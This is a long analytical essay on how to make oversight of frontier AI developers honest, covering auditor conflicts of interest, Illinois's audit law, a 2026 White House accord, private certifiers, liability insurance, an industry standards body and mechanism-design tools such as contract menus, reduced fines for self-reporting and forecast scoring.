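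House prices fell further than most people expected, so the downgrades alone do not prove bias. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite are better evidence. John Griffin and Dragon Tang found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its ratings business team. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

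Competition between rating agencies can make the bias worse. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as Fitch, the third large agency, gained market share, its two main rivals gave higher ratings that predicted default less well. Likewise, an AI developer may get a more lenient audit if it can choose among many auditors than if only one is available.

American lawmakers came close to adopting a remedy like Gujarat's. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to new securities of this kind, but the final law required only a study. The SEC never adopted the plan, so issuers still choose and pay the agencies.

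### Illinois's audits

SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, made Illinois the first American state to require audits of frontier developers. The law lets the developer choose the auditor. From January 2028, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year, with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain each failure and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted version and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

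Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law also has detailed rules for screening auditors for conflicts of interest. Such rules usually stop auditors from owning shares in a client or selling it other services, but they cannot remove the auditor's wish to be hired again next year, which was the main problem in Gujarat.

The audit covers compliance with the law and the company's internal controls, not the safety of its models. Since developers write their own safety frameworks, a company could write a weak one, follow it exactly and get a clean report. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but those standards were developed for company accounts and are of little use in judging a test for biological weapons risks.

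The attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but a bad audit report does not stop a release or bring an automatic fine. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns companies that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. The law firm suggests that they review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. The risk of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to fix problems before the audit, but also to prefer a lenient auditor.

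Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins. A trial could bring improvements. It would also let a company find out how strict an auditor is before hiring one for the official audit.

Illinois could remove much of the conflict of interest with a small amendment that has the state choose and pay the auditors. The law already lets the state charge large developers a proportional fee to cover the cost of running the scheme. If seven developers paid $5 million each, the $35 million would cover seven audits at $4 million each and leave $7 million for repeating a sample of the tests.

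A less drastic option is to inspect the auditors. After Enron, Congress gave a nonprofit board the power to decide who may audit listed companies, and to inspect and fine those auditors. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors in countries that allowed the board's inspections with those in countries that blocked them. Auditors who could be inspected were more likely to warn that a client might fail or had weak financial controls. The companies still chose and paid these auditors, so inspection seems to help even when that conflict of interest remains.

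### The White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, calls for audits that are not backed by law. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and the chip maker Nvidia signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems found.

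The accord set no dates, but in December the companies agreed to some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
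| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of the board review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Oddly, each company must hire its auditor up to a month before it must have the standards the auditor would check. The standards are also the company's own. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, so a committee could meet in January without an audit to discuss.

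A developer that ignored a bad report would break a promise but would not break the law. President Trump called the accord morally binding, and the task force that oversees it has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Shareholders could still use the report in a lawsuit against directors who ignored it. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

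| | Illinois's SB 315 | White House accord | Gujarat's experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Developer | Developer | Random draw |
| Who pays | Developer | Developer | Central pool |
| Who receives the findings | State officials, and the public in redacted form | Board committee | Regulator |
| After a bad report | The state can sue for a fine | The committee should see that the company fixes the problem | The regulator can fine or close the plant |

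Customers could put some pressure on auditors to be strict. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, now runs a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits. He told Fortune that large businesses might demand audits before buying a model (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). A bank that uses a model to handle payments would want an honest report on whether the model is reliable, but customers have little reason to pay for checks on dangers to other people.

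### Private regulators and certificates

*Regulatory Markets*, by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a larger role for private overseers. The government would choose the outcome it wants, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can show they achieve it. Companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. Hadfield and Clark expect competition among the regulators to produce better methods of oversight, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions. A private regulator could also work in several countries, with a licence from each.

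Developers would still choose their regulator, so they could look for a lenient one. The government is supposed to prevent this by checking each regulator's results, which is feasible when the harm is common. If one regulator's clients approve twice as many fraudulent payments as another's, officials can see the difference within months. Catastrophes are too rare for this check to work. Suppose five developers use a regulator so lax that each has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster. There is still a 78% chance that five years will pass without one, in which case the regulator would probably keep its licence.

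Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a voluntary system in which government-approved private bodies certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models. Several certifying bodies would compete, with safeguards against lowering their standards to attract developers.

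Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, has turned the idea into model legislation and calls the certifiers independent verification organisations. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* stresses that the company that builds a model, the body that tests it and the government that sets the standard would be separate. According to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, Fathom's version gives a certified company a "rebuttable presumption" that it met a heightened standard of care. A court would assume that the company had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise.

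Legal protection gives developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it also makes a lenient certifier more valuable to them. If a certificate saves a developer $200 million a year in expected damages, the developer can afford a very large fee, and a certifier that refuses to grant the certificate may lose that fee to a competitor. An undeserved certificate would make it harder for victims to win compensation. A law could reduce this danger by cancelling the protection whenever a certifier had missed something that a competent one would have found, because developers would then lose money by choosing a careless certifier.

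AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reviews several versions of the idea that lawmakers have taken up. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations, which would report to federal overseers. California's SB 813 would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed in the 2026 session. Connecticut has passed a pilot scheme with up to five organisations, whose certificates will help a company in court without fully protecting it. The essay objects that in all of these schemes, developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that judge them.

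### Compulsory insurance

The AI Frontiers essay, which the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) also published, proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. The developer would still pay the insurer, but the insurer would lose its own money if it misjudged the risk.

Suppose every developer must carry $1 billion of insurance. If a careful developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a claim for the full amount, the insurer must charge it at least $1 million a year to break even. The insurer must charge a careless developer with a 1% chance at least $10 million. An insurer that mistakes the careless developer for the careful one loses $9 million a year on average, so it has a reason to inspect before it sets the price, whereas a lenient auditor loses nothing unless someone exposes its mistake. The careless developer also has a reason to become careful, because doing so can save it $9 million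 a year in premiums.

LawAI adds that insurers may pay for safety improvements that no single client would buy. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door, which benefits a company that insures the whole neighbourhood but not the house's owner. Similarly, an insurer that covered several developers might fund research into safer models, because safer models would reduce claims from all of them.

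But insurers have to be able to assess the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that they cannot tell which models their clients run, how the clients manage them or whether the promised safeguards exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still learned only to price risk, not to verify their clients' precautions. A law that made insurance compulsory could also give insurers the right to inspect models and test results. Insurers might still compete for business by charging too little, as they often do after several years without large claims.

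Some harms are too large to insure fully. If a disaster would cause $100 billion of damage and the policy covers $1 billion, the insurer bears only 1% of the loss. At a 1% yearly chance of disaster, the average damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer needs to charge only $10 million a year to cover its expected payouts. The developer's limited liability leaves a similar gap, since victims cannot collect more from the company than it owns.

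American nuclear operators have a financial stake in each other's safety. They buy about $500 million of insurance for each site, and if an accident causes more damage than that, every reactor owner must contribute to a common fund, which raises the total to about $16 billion. Five frontier developers would have to promise $3.2 billion each to match that total. The largest could afford it, and they would have a good reason to ask how safely their competitors work. But $16 billion would cover only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

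Compulsory insurance also conflicts with Ball's plan, because insurers base their premiums on the risk of successful lawsuits against their clients. If a certificate protects a developer from lawsuits over misuse, its insurer has no reason to care about misuse.

### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the usual model for an industry body to oversee AI. It is a private nonprofit that writes rules for American securities brokers, inspects them and punishes those who break the rules. It has more than 3,000 member firms, and their fees provide most of its income. Its board has more governors from outside the industry than from within it.

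FINRA's power comes from federal law. A brokerage that deals with the public normally has to join, so expulsion can put it out of business. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its punishments, inspects its work and can remove its officers.

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, showed why that supervision is necessary. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many of the most active Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the association had failed to police its own members, and the association agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. The SEC had the legal power to force a change, but it acted only after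 two outsiders had found the pattern in public data, and few such data exist for AI.

FINRA's more recent record is mixed. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of that group found another job in the industry within a year. They could do the study only because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary records, which no AI body does for developers.

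### An equivalent for AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI in July 2026. The administration also considered one, but its plan has stalled. Daws reported in October that Jay Clayton, who leads the White House task force, may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The deadlines the companies accepted in December did not cover such an organisation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have gone ahead with their own plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they want to launch by early 2027.

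Supporters have good arguments about speed and expertise. The three companies can start without waiting for Congress, and they employ many of the people who understand the technology. They could revise a standard in weeks, while an agency may need years to change a rule. If each company paid $30 million a year, the authority would have nine times the budget of the Commerce Department's testing center, and it would not have to follow government pay scales.

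Nuclear power again offers some encouragement. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and shares its assessments with the companies' chief executives. The operators knew that another accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry. AI developers may fear the same after a disaster. But most nuclear operators had local monopolies at the time, so they lost no customers by helping one another. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and each gains if a standard delays the others. The nuclear institute also worked alongside a government regulator that could close a plant.

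The companies that write a standard can use it to keep competitors out. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit, fearing competition from cheaper plastic pipe, recruited 230 people to join a private standards association and vote against approving the plastic version, which lost by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel makers' role in setting a standard did not protect them from antitrust law. An AI authority could similarly keep competitors out by requiring an expensive security system that its founders already have, or by writing rules that developers of freely downloadable models cannot meet.

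Antitrust law also makes honest cooperation risky. An agreement to delay dangerous models might protect the public, but it would also be an agreement between competitors to limit what they sell. Ball notes that companies which share safety information directly may break antitrust law, and he sees a third party as the solution. An industry authority could be that third party, but its members would have better legal protection if a government agency supervised their decisions, as the SEC does for brokers.

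American courts also limit how much public power a private body can hold. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. The court thought FINRA probably could not have unreviewed power to put a company out of business. A private AI authority that Congress allowed to block models would face the same objection unless an agency could review its decisions first. Without the power to block models, the authority could not stop a developer that disliked a decision from leaving the organization.

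Legal review would not settle who should make the decisions. Hadfield and Clark accept that engineers can write standards for boilers, because everyone agrees on the need to prevent explosions. But they argue in *Regulatory Markets* that many AI standards require political choices, which industry experts who do not answer to voters should not make. One such choice is how much risk of catastrophe a country should accept in return for faster medical research. Clark's company is now one of the three planning the authority.

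In a September 2026 article for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, former Treasury official Graham Steele draws on the history of finance to criticise self-regulation for AI. An AI authority would compare especially badly with FINRA on funding and membership. If one brokerage leaves or goes bankrupt, FINRA loses little income. If three developers fund an AI authority equally and one leaves, the authority loses a third of its income. Its staff would therefore have a reason to avoid offending any of them, as savings-bank supervisors did before 2008.

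Congress could make the authority more like FINRA by requiring every frontier developer to join, setting fees by formula, giving outsiders a majority on the board and naming an agency to approve its rules. That agency would need enough expertise to recognize a weak rule. The SEC has thousands of staff and decades of experience supervising brokers, while the Commerce Department's testing center is small and has no power over developers. Self-regulation could reduce officials' routine work, but the government would still need a capable regulator.

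## Designing rules so that honesty pays

Inspectors, informants and auditors can narrow the gap between what a developer knows and what its regulator knows. Another approach is mechanism design, a branch of economics that starts with the outcome a rule-maker wants and works out which rules would lead self-interested parties to produce it. For AI safety, that would mean rules that make a developer better off reporting a bad test result than hiding it.

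### The revelation principle

Leonid Hurwicz founded mechanism design in 1960, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007). He described a mechanism as a game in which people send messages and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome. In an auction, for example, the messages are bids, and the rule decides who wins and what they pay. A rule is incentive-compatible if honesty is each party's best choice.

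The revelation principle, which Allan Gibbard first stated in 1973, reduces the number of rules a rule-maker has to compare. Suppose a regulator asks developers how many weeks of testing their models need, and every developer does best by giving half the true figure. The regulator can announce that it will halve whatever figure it receives and then apply the old rule. A developer that tells the truth now gets what it used to get by lying, so it has no reason to lie. The same method works for more complicated rules. If a rule achieves some result when people answer it strategically, an incentive-compatible rule, under which people do best by telling the truth, can achieve the same result. The rule-maker therefore only needs to compare incentive-compatible rules.

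Rules that reward honesty can still prevent some worthwhile sales. The Academy gives the example of a piano whose owner and possible buyer each know only their own valuation, which is between 0 and 1. Under the best voluntary arrangement, they trade only if the buyer's valuation is at least 0.25 higher than the owner's, even though a sale with a smaller gap could also benefit both.

### A menu of safety levels

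In 1982 David Baron and Roger Myerson used these tools to work out how to regulate a monopoly that knows its costs when the regulator does not. A small example shows how their method would apply to AI safety.

Let *q* be a model's safety level, with all money in units of $100 million. Reaching level *q* costs the developer θ*q*²/2, where θ is 1 for a low-cost developer and 2 for a high-cost one. The regulator thinks the two types are equally likely, but only the developer knows its θ. The public gains 4*q* and pays the developer *T* for the work.

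If the regulator knew θ, it would choose *q* to maximise 4*q* − θ*q*²/2, which gives *q* = 4/θ. The low-cost developer would reach level 4 and the high-cost developer level 2. The regulator would pay each developer exactly its cost, which is 8 for the first and 4 for the second.

If the regulator offers the same two contracts without knowing θ, a low-cost developer will lie and claim to have high costs. It would gain nothing from the level 4 contract, which pays 8 and costs it 8 to meet, but it would keep 2 from the level 2 contract, which pays 4 and costs it only 2.

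To stop this, the regulator must make honesty at least as profitable as lying. The contracts meant for the low-cost and high-cost developers set safety levels *q*₁ and *q*₂, respectively.

- The high-cost developer must cover its costs, so its payment is *T*₂ = *q*₂².
- A low-cost developer that took this contract would spend only *q*₂²/2 and keep *q*₂²/2.
- Its own contract must leave it just as well off, so *T*₁ = *q*₁²/2 + *q*₂²/2.

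The public's average gain is then

½(4*q*₁ − *q*₁²/2 − *q*₂²/2) + ½(4*q*₂ − *q*₂²).

This is largest when *q*₁ = 4 and 4 − 3*q*₂ = 0, or *q*₂ = 4/3. The low-cost developer keeps an information rent of (4/3)²/2 = 8/9, or about $89 million. The high-cost developer has no reason to take the low-cost developer's contract, which would pay it 8.9 for work that would cost it 16.

| Rule | Safety, low-cost developer | Safety, high-cost developer | Information rent | Public's average gain |
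|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator knows the costs | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Best menu | 4 | 4/3 | 8/9 | 5⅓ |
| Menu with a minimum level of 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| One contract for everyone | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The best menu accepts less safety from the high-cost developer, because a more generous contract for that developer would also be more tempting to the low-cost developer. A public worried about catastrophes would probably reject this menu, since the example assumes that each step in safety is worth the same amount. Requiring a safety level of at least 2 would cost the public a third of a unit, or about $33 million, which is modest if the lowest levels of safety matter most.

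Laffont and Tirole extended the method in 1986 to companies that can also reduce their costs through effort the regulator cannot see. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014) explains, the most efficient company chooses a fixed price and keeps whatever it saves, while the others choose contracts under which the government pays part of any overrun. The full menu of contracts is complicated, but William Rogerson showed in 2003 that, under certain assumptions, offering only a fixed price or full reimbursement gives at least three-quarters of the full menu's benefit. Some American regulators have offered companies roughly this choice.

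### What a government could offer instead of money

Regulators rarely have the legal power to pay the companies they oversee, so an AI regulator would need to offer something else that developers value, such as faster review. If releasing a model a month earlier is worth $100 million, the information rent in the example equals about 27 days of earlier release. But the whole payment to the low-cost developer is $889 million, or almost nine months. A regulator can offer that much time only if its ordinary review is very slow, and it would then have a reason to keep ordinary review slow.

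Lighter inspection is riskier, because the menu works only if the regulator can check that the developer delivered the promised safety level. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) warns that AI companies may manipulate the information they share, much as banks game regulators' stress tests. A regulator could safely offer less paperwork or fewer routine meetings, but it should not offer fewer tests.

Government contracts are closer to a cash reward, but their terms matter. The Academy notes that when buyers cannot judge quality before they buy, a fixed price tempts the seller to cut quality. Few buyers can judge a model's safety in advance, so a government would do better to reimburse developers for safety work it can verify than to pay a flat sum for a "safe" model.

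A government that can forbid a release has a stronger tool than any of these. If market access is worth 20 to each developer in the example, both would accept level 4 without payment, since even the high-cost developer would spend only 16. The EU can forbid releases, but the White House accord is voluntary, so under it the government would have to make safety worthwhile for developers.

### Fines for companies that confess

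Kaplow and Shavell studied a cheaper way to get information: fining companies less if they report their own violations. Suppose a developer that breaks a rule has a 10% chance of being caught and fined $50 million, so staying silent costs it $5 million on average. In general, a company reports itself if the reduced fine is at most *pF*, where *p* is the probability of detection and *F* is the full fine.

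A reduced fine of exactly $5 million for companies that confess deters violations as well as the old system did, because a company considering a violation expects to lose the same amount either way. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) identifies two advantages: officials don't have to track down the companies that confess, and those companies face a certain penalty instead of a gamble. A much lower fine would weaken deterrence. With a $1 million fine, a developer that could save $3 million by skipping a required test would skip it and confess. Officials must also keep investigating companies that stay silent, or *p*, the chance of being caught, will fall and fewer companies will confess.

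For AI developers, the fine may be the smallest part of the cost. Suppose that publicity and delays cost the company another amount *D* whenever the violation comes out. It then confesses only if the reduced fine is at most

*pF* − (1 − *p*)*D*.

With *D* = $10 million, the highest fine the company would accept for confessing is $5 million − $9 million, or −$4 million, so even a full pardon would not be enough. Raising the chance of detection to about 17% would make a full pardon just sufficient. Keeping reports confidential could also help by lowering *D*. If *D* fell to $2 million, the company would confess as long as the fine was no more than $3.2 million. Under California's maximum fine of $1 million, a developer with a 10% chance of being caught would accept a fine of at most $100,000 for confessing, even if confessing cost it nothing else.

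### A licence that only safe developers want

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, try to design a rule under which unsafe companies choose to stay out of the market. A company pays an entry fee, *C*, and receives a licence that lets it earn more when its model does well in tests, up to a cap, *R*. The rule works if an unsafe company can expect to earn no more than *C* from any licence, while every safe company can find one that earns it more than *C*.

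Suppose the fee is $15 million and a company that passes the test may earn up to $250 million. If an unsafe model has a 6% chance of passing, its developer earns $15 million on average before the fee, and so gains nothing by entering. The developer of a safe model with an 80% chance of passing earns $200 million on average before the fee. Retaking the test does not help the unsafe model's developer if it must pay the fee each time, because it would need about 17 attempts on average, costing $250 million in total, to win a licence worth $250 million.

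Companies could write their own licences, provided the regulator checks that no unsafe company could expect to profit from them. This shifts the burden of proof to the company, which knows more about its model than the regulator does and must choose the evidence it is willing to bet on.

Singh and colleagues tried the method on two programs that sorted pictures of birds into land and water species. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so the first program learned to rely on the background. The second used a training method that made this shortcut less useful. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the second program's licence rose to the cap as test results accumulated, while the first never recovered its fee. This shows that the calculation works on a small, well-understood problem, but nobody has tried it on a frontier model.

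Their main result is that a perfect rule exists only if every random mixture of forbidden models is also forbidden. Many safety checklists fail this condition. Suppose a law requires a model to refuse at least 90% of dangerous biology requests and at least 90% of dangerous hacking requests. Model A refuses 100% of the biology requests and 82% of the hacking requests, and Model B does the reverse, so both fail. A company that sends each request to one of the two models at random, with equal probability, refuses 91% of both kinds and passes, although it has improved neither model.

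The regulator could also forbid every mixture, but it would exclude an honest company whose single model scores 91% on both tests, because its results look the same as a mixture's. Or it could set one threshold for the average of the two scores. Mixing models cannot raise the average above that of the better model, but excellent results on hacking could make up for poor ones on biology. For catastrophic risks, it may be better to keep the separate thresholds, accept that the rule is imperfect, and require companies to submit each model separately.

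### A prize for the safer model

A minimum standard gives a company no reason to exceed it. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding a contest. Developers submit their models, and the regulator rejects any that fall below the minimum. The regulator then pairs the rest at random and rewards the safer model in each pair, for example with a tax credit or faster review. Developers pay for their safety work whether they win or lose.

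Suppose each developer values the reward at between $0 and $100 million, with every value equally likely. In Bornstein and colleagues' formula, a developer that values it at *v* million dollars spends *v*²/200 million dollars more than the minimum standard requires. If *v* is 60, the developer spends an extra $18 million for a 60% chance of winning, compared with nothing extra if there were no contest.

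Bornstein and colleagues calculate that the contest would raise compliance by 20% and participation by 15% compared with a bare minimum standard. These figures come from simulations with assumed values, not data from real companies. The method also needs a single score that ranks models by safety, and five to ten frontier developers would form only two to five pairs. A contest could also discourage developers from sharing safety techniques, because a competitor that received one might use it to win the prize. Rewarding every developer that passed a second, higher threshold would avoid this, but the regulator would have to guess where to set it.

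### Minimum standards that lower safety

A minimum standard can reduce safety if it applies to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The two companies first agree how to share the revenue. The developer then sets the model's initial safety level, and the specialist can raise it. Revenue rises with the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

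Take the simplest case, in which each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue and the companies share it equally.

| Rule | Safety added by developer | Safety added by specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

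If the law sets a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist alone, the developer can stop spending on safety because it knows the specialist must do the work. The specialist just breaks even, so it stays in business, but safety falls slightly. Safety also falls in Laufer and colleagues' own example, where the companies renegotiate their shares after the rule is announced. They prove that whenever both companies get some of the revenue, some weak minimum reduces safety in this way.

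In the paper's model, a minimum safety standard at or above the existing level cannot reduce safety. Safety can fall when the law sets the minimum slightly below current practice and applies it only to the companies that use AI models.

In the example, setting minimums for both companies doubles safety and raises both profits. The companies would not meet these minimums on their own. If the developer voluntarily brought the model to 0.5, the specialist would stop at 0.75, which would raise its own profit to 0.31 and cut the developer's to 0.125. The developer expects this, so it spends less. A legal minimum lets each company rely on the other, which may be one honest reason why companies ask for regulation.

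Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a market in which several competing companies buy access to one developer's model and bear the cost of its accidents. A safety minimum for those companies never reduces the developer's spending on safety, so the backfiring effect does not occur. The order of events may explain the difference. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies settle their shares before anyone invests. Tsoy's developer invests first and then negotiates its fee, so it earns more from a safer model.

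Tsoy still finds that the developer may invest too little, because its fees do not capture all the benefit its customers receive. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement, so it applies better to a chatbot that gives bad legal advice than to one that helps make a weapon. Both papers support regulating the developer directly. A regulator that covers only the companies using an AI model should at least find out how they share costs and revenue with its developer.

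### Honest forecasts from officials

The same methods can make overseers more honest. Suppose an agency wants an evaluator's honest estimate of the chance that a new model will cause a reportable incident within a year. The evaluator believes the chance is 20%. If the agency fines the evaluator in proportion to the error, the evaluator minimizes the expected fine by reporting 0%, because an incident probably won't happen.

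The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, fixes this by squaring the error. If the evaluator reports a probability *r*, the penalty is (1 − *r*)² if an incident happens and *r*² if it does not. On average, the evaluator expects

0.2(1 − *r*)² + 0.8*r*² = 0.16 + (*r* − 0.2)².

The last term is zero only when *r* = 0.2, so the evaluator does best by reporting honestly. If the agency multiplies the score by $100,000 and subtracts the result from a bonus, an evaluator who believes 20% but reports 5% loses $2,250 on average.

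That is enough to discourage carelessness but not to outweigh the prospect of a well-paid job with the developer. The incentive also nearly disappears for rare events. If an evaluator believes the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% and reports zero, the expected loss is $100,000 × 0.001², or ten cents. An agency should therefore score forecasts of common events, such as whether a model will fail a particular test or whether outsiders will get past its safeguards within a month. Persistently bad forecasts of these events would be a warning, though good ones would not prove that an evaluator can judge catastrophic risk.

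Deferred pay gives officials a reason to care about what people discover later. Gary Becker and George Stigler's 1974 proposal for higher pay also included a pension that dishonest officers would forfeit. If an agency held back $50,000 a year for four years, and a later review had a 20% chance of exposing a hidden test result, an official who hid the result would lose an expected $40,000. Officials should lose the money for concealing evidence, not for the incident itself, since a careful evaluator can be unlucky. The agency should add the deferred pay to the normal salary, because withholding part of that salary would leave recruits with less to spend now.

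### Random cases and divided regulators

Random assignment makes it harder for a developer to cultivate a friendly official in advance. If a case is assigned at random among ten evaluators, a favour to one of them has only a 10% chance of being useful. The agency should make the draw late, because a developer that knows who the evaluator is can try to win that person over. Random assignment does not stop an official who wants a job in the industry from being lenient with every company, and it did not stop patent examiners from favouring future employers.

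Dividing the work between regulators can also reduce what each could offer a company in return for a bribe. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued in 1999 that when regulators may be corruptible, giving each only part of the information about a company limits the damage they can do and makes collusion cheaper to prevent.

Suppose one agency tests what a model can do and another tests its safeguards, and a bad report from either delays the launch. If a single regulator did both jobs, its silence would be worth $500 million to the developer. With two agencies, the developer might think there is an even chance that the second will report a problem even if the first stays silent. The first agency's silence is then worth only $250 million. If an official receives 2% of what the developer spends on favours, the reward needed to keep that official honest falls from $10 million to $5 million.

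Divided regulators may miss a danger that is visible only when their findings are combined. One agency may dismiss a worrying ability because it assumes the model's safeguards are strong, while the other dismisses a weak safeguard because it assumes the model lacks that ability. Someone must therefore see both reports, but does not need the power to change them. The two agencies also need separate budgets and bosses so that a developer cannot influence both through a shared superior.

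### Companies that cannot pay and governments that cannot promise

Fines and liability work only up to the amount a company can pay. In 1986 Steven Shavell showed that companies that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care and do too much of the dangerous activity. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion could cause a $100 billion disaster, and a precaution would cut the chance from 2% to 1%. The precaution is worth $1 billion to society, but a developer that considers only its own losses will pay at most $100 million for it.

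Compulsory insurance closes part of this gap. So do rules that apply before any harm occurs, such as required tests or an entry fee, because the company cannot escape them by going bankrupt. The largest developers are worth far more than $10 billion, so fines for hiding evidence are credible, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

Many of these schemes also depend on the government keeping its word. In the menu, a low-cost developer that chooses level 4 reveals that its costs are low. Next year the regulator can demand level 4 again and pay only $800 million, which eliminates the developer's information rent. If the developer instead pretends to have high costs, it earns about $89 million this year. A regulator that believes it will then offer $400 million for level 2 next year, which earns the developer another $200 million. The developer therefore earns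 about $289 million over two years by lying, compared with $89 million by being honest. Laffont and Tirole studied this problem in 1988. Without a binding promise, the regulator must pay much more to get truthful information or do without it.

A law or a contract lasting several years makes the government's promise more credible, but a rule that suits today's models may be dangerous for those released two years later. The government could promise never to use a developer's disclosures to raise its fees or reduce its payments, while keeping the right to demand new safeguards if the evidence of danger changes. But a company that has seen the White House punish a competitor for political reasons may doubt any promise that the president can withdraw.

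### What the developer does not know

These rules reward a company for revealing what it knows. Singh and colleagues assume that each company is certain whether its model is safe, but frontier developers are often unsure. In the earlier licence example, an unsafe company breaks even by applying, so a developer that sees any chance its model is safe will pay the $15 million fee and apply. The test would still stop 94% of the unsafe models, but the fee would no longer deter their developers from applying.

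A higher fee would make developers more cautious. At $50 million, a developer applies if it thinks its model has at least a 19% chance of being safe. To discourage every developer that is less than 90% sure, the fee must be about $181 million. A fee that high would leave a developer that was certain of its model's safety with an average profit of less than $20 million. But it would also give developers a reason to test their own models thoroughly before applying, which disclosure laws often don't, because an early bad result would save them the fee.

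### Who writes the rules

The theory usually assumes that the rule-maker has good intentions. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out in its account of the 2007 prize that whoever chooses an institution may choose one that serves their own interests. An administration could offer fast review or large contracts to developers that support it and call these benefits rewards for safety. That danger may be one reason regulators rarely have the power to pay companies. Favouritism will be harder to hide if an agency must publish its menu in advance and offer every developer the same terms.

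Even an honest rule-maker depends on estimates that the industry can influence. The regulator in the example chose the best menu by assuming that half of developers have low costs. If companies persuaded it that only a fifth do, it would raise the high-cost developer's safety level from 1.33 to 1.78, and a low-cost developer's rent would rise from $89 million to $158 million. The regulator would be applying the theory correctly but using a wrong estimate. It could protect itself by commissioning its own engineering estimates and comparing costs across developers, which is easier when several companies do similar safety work.
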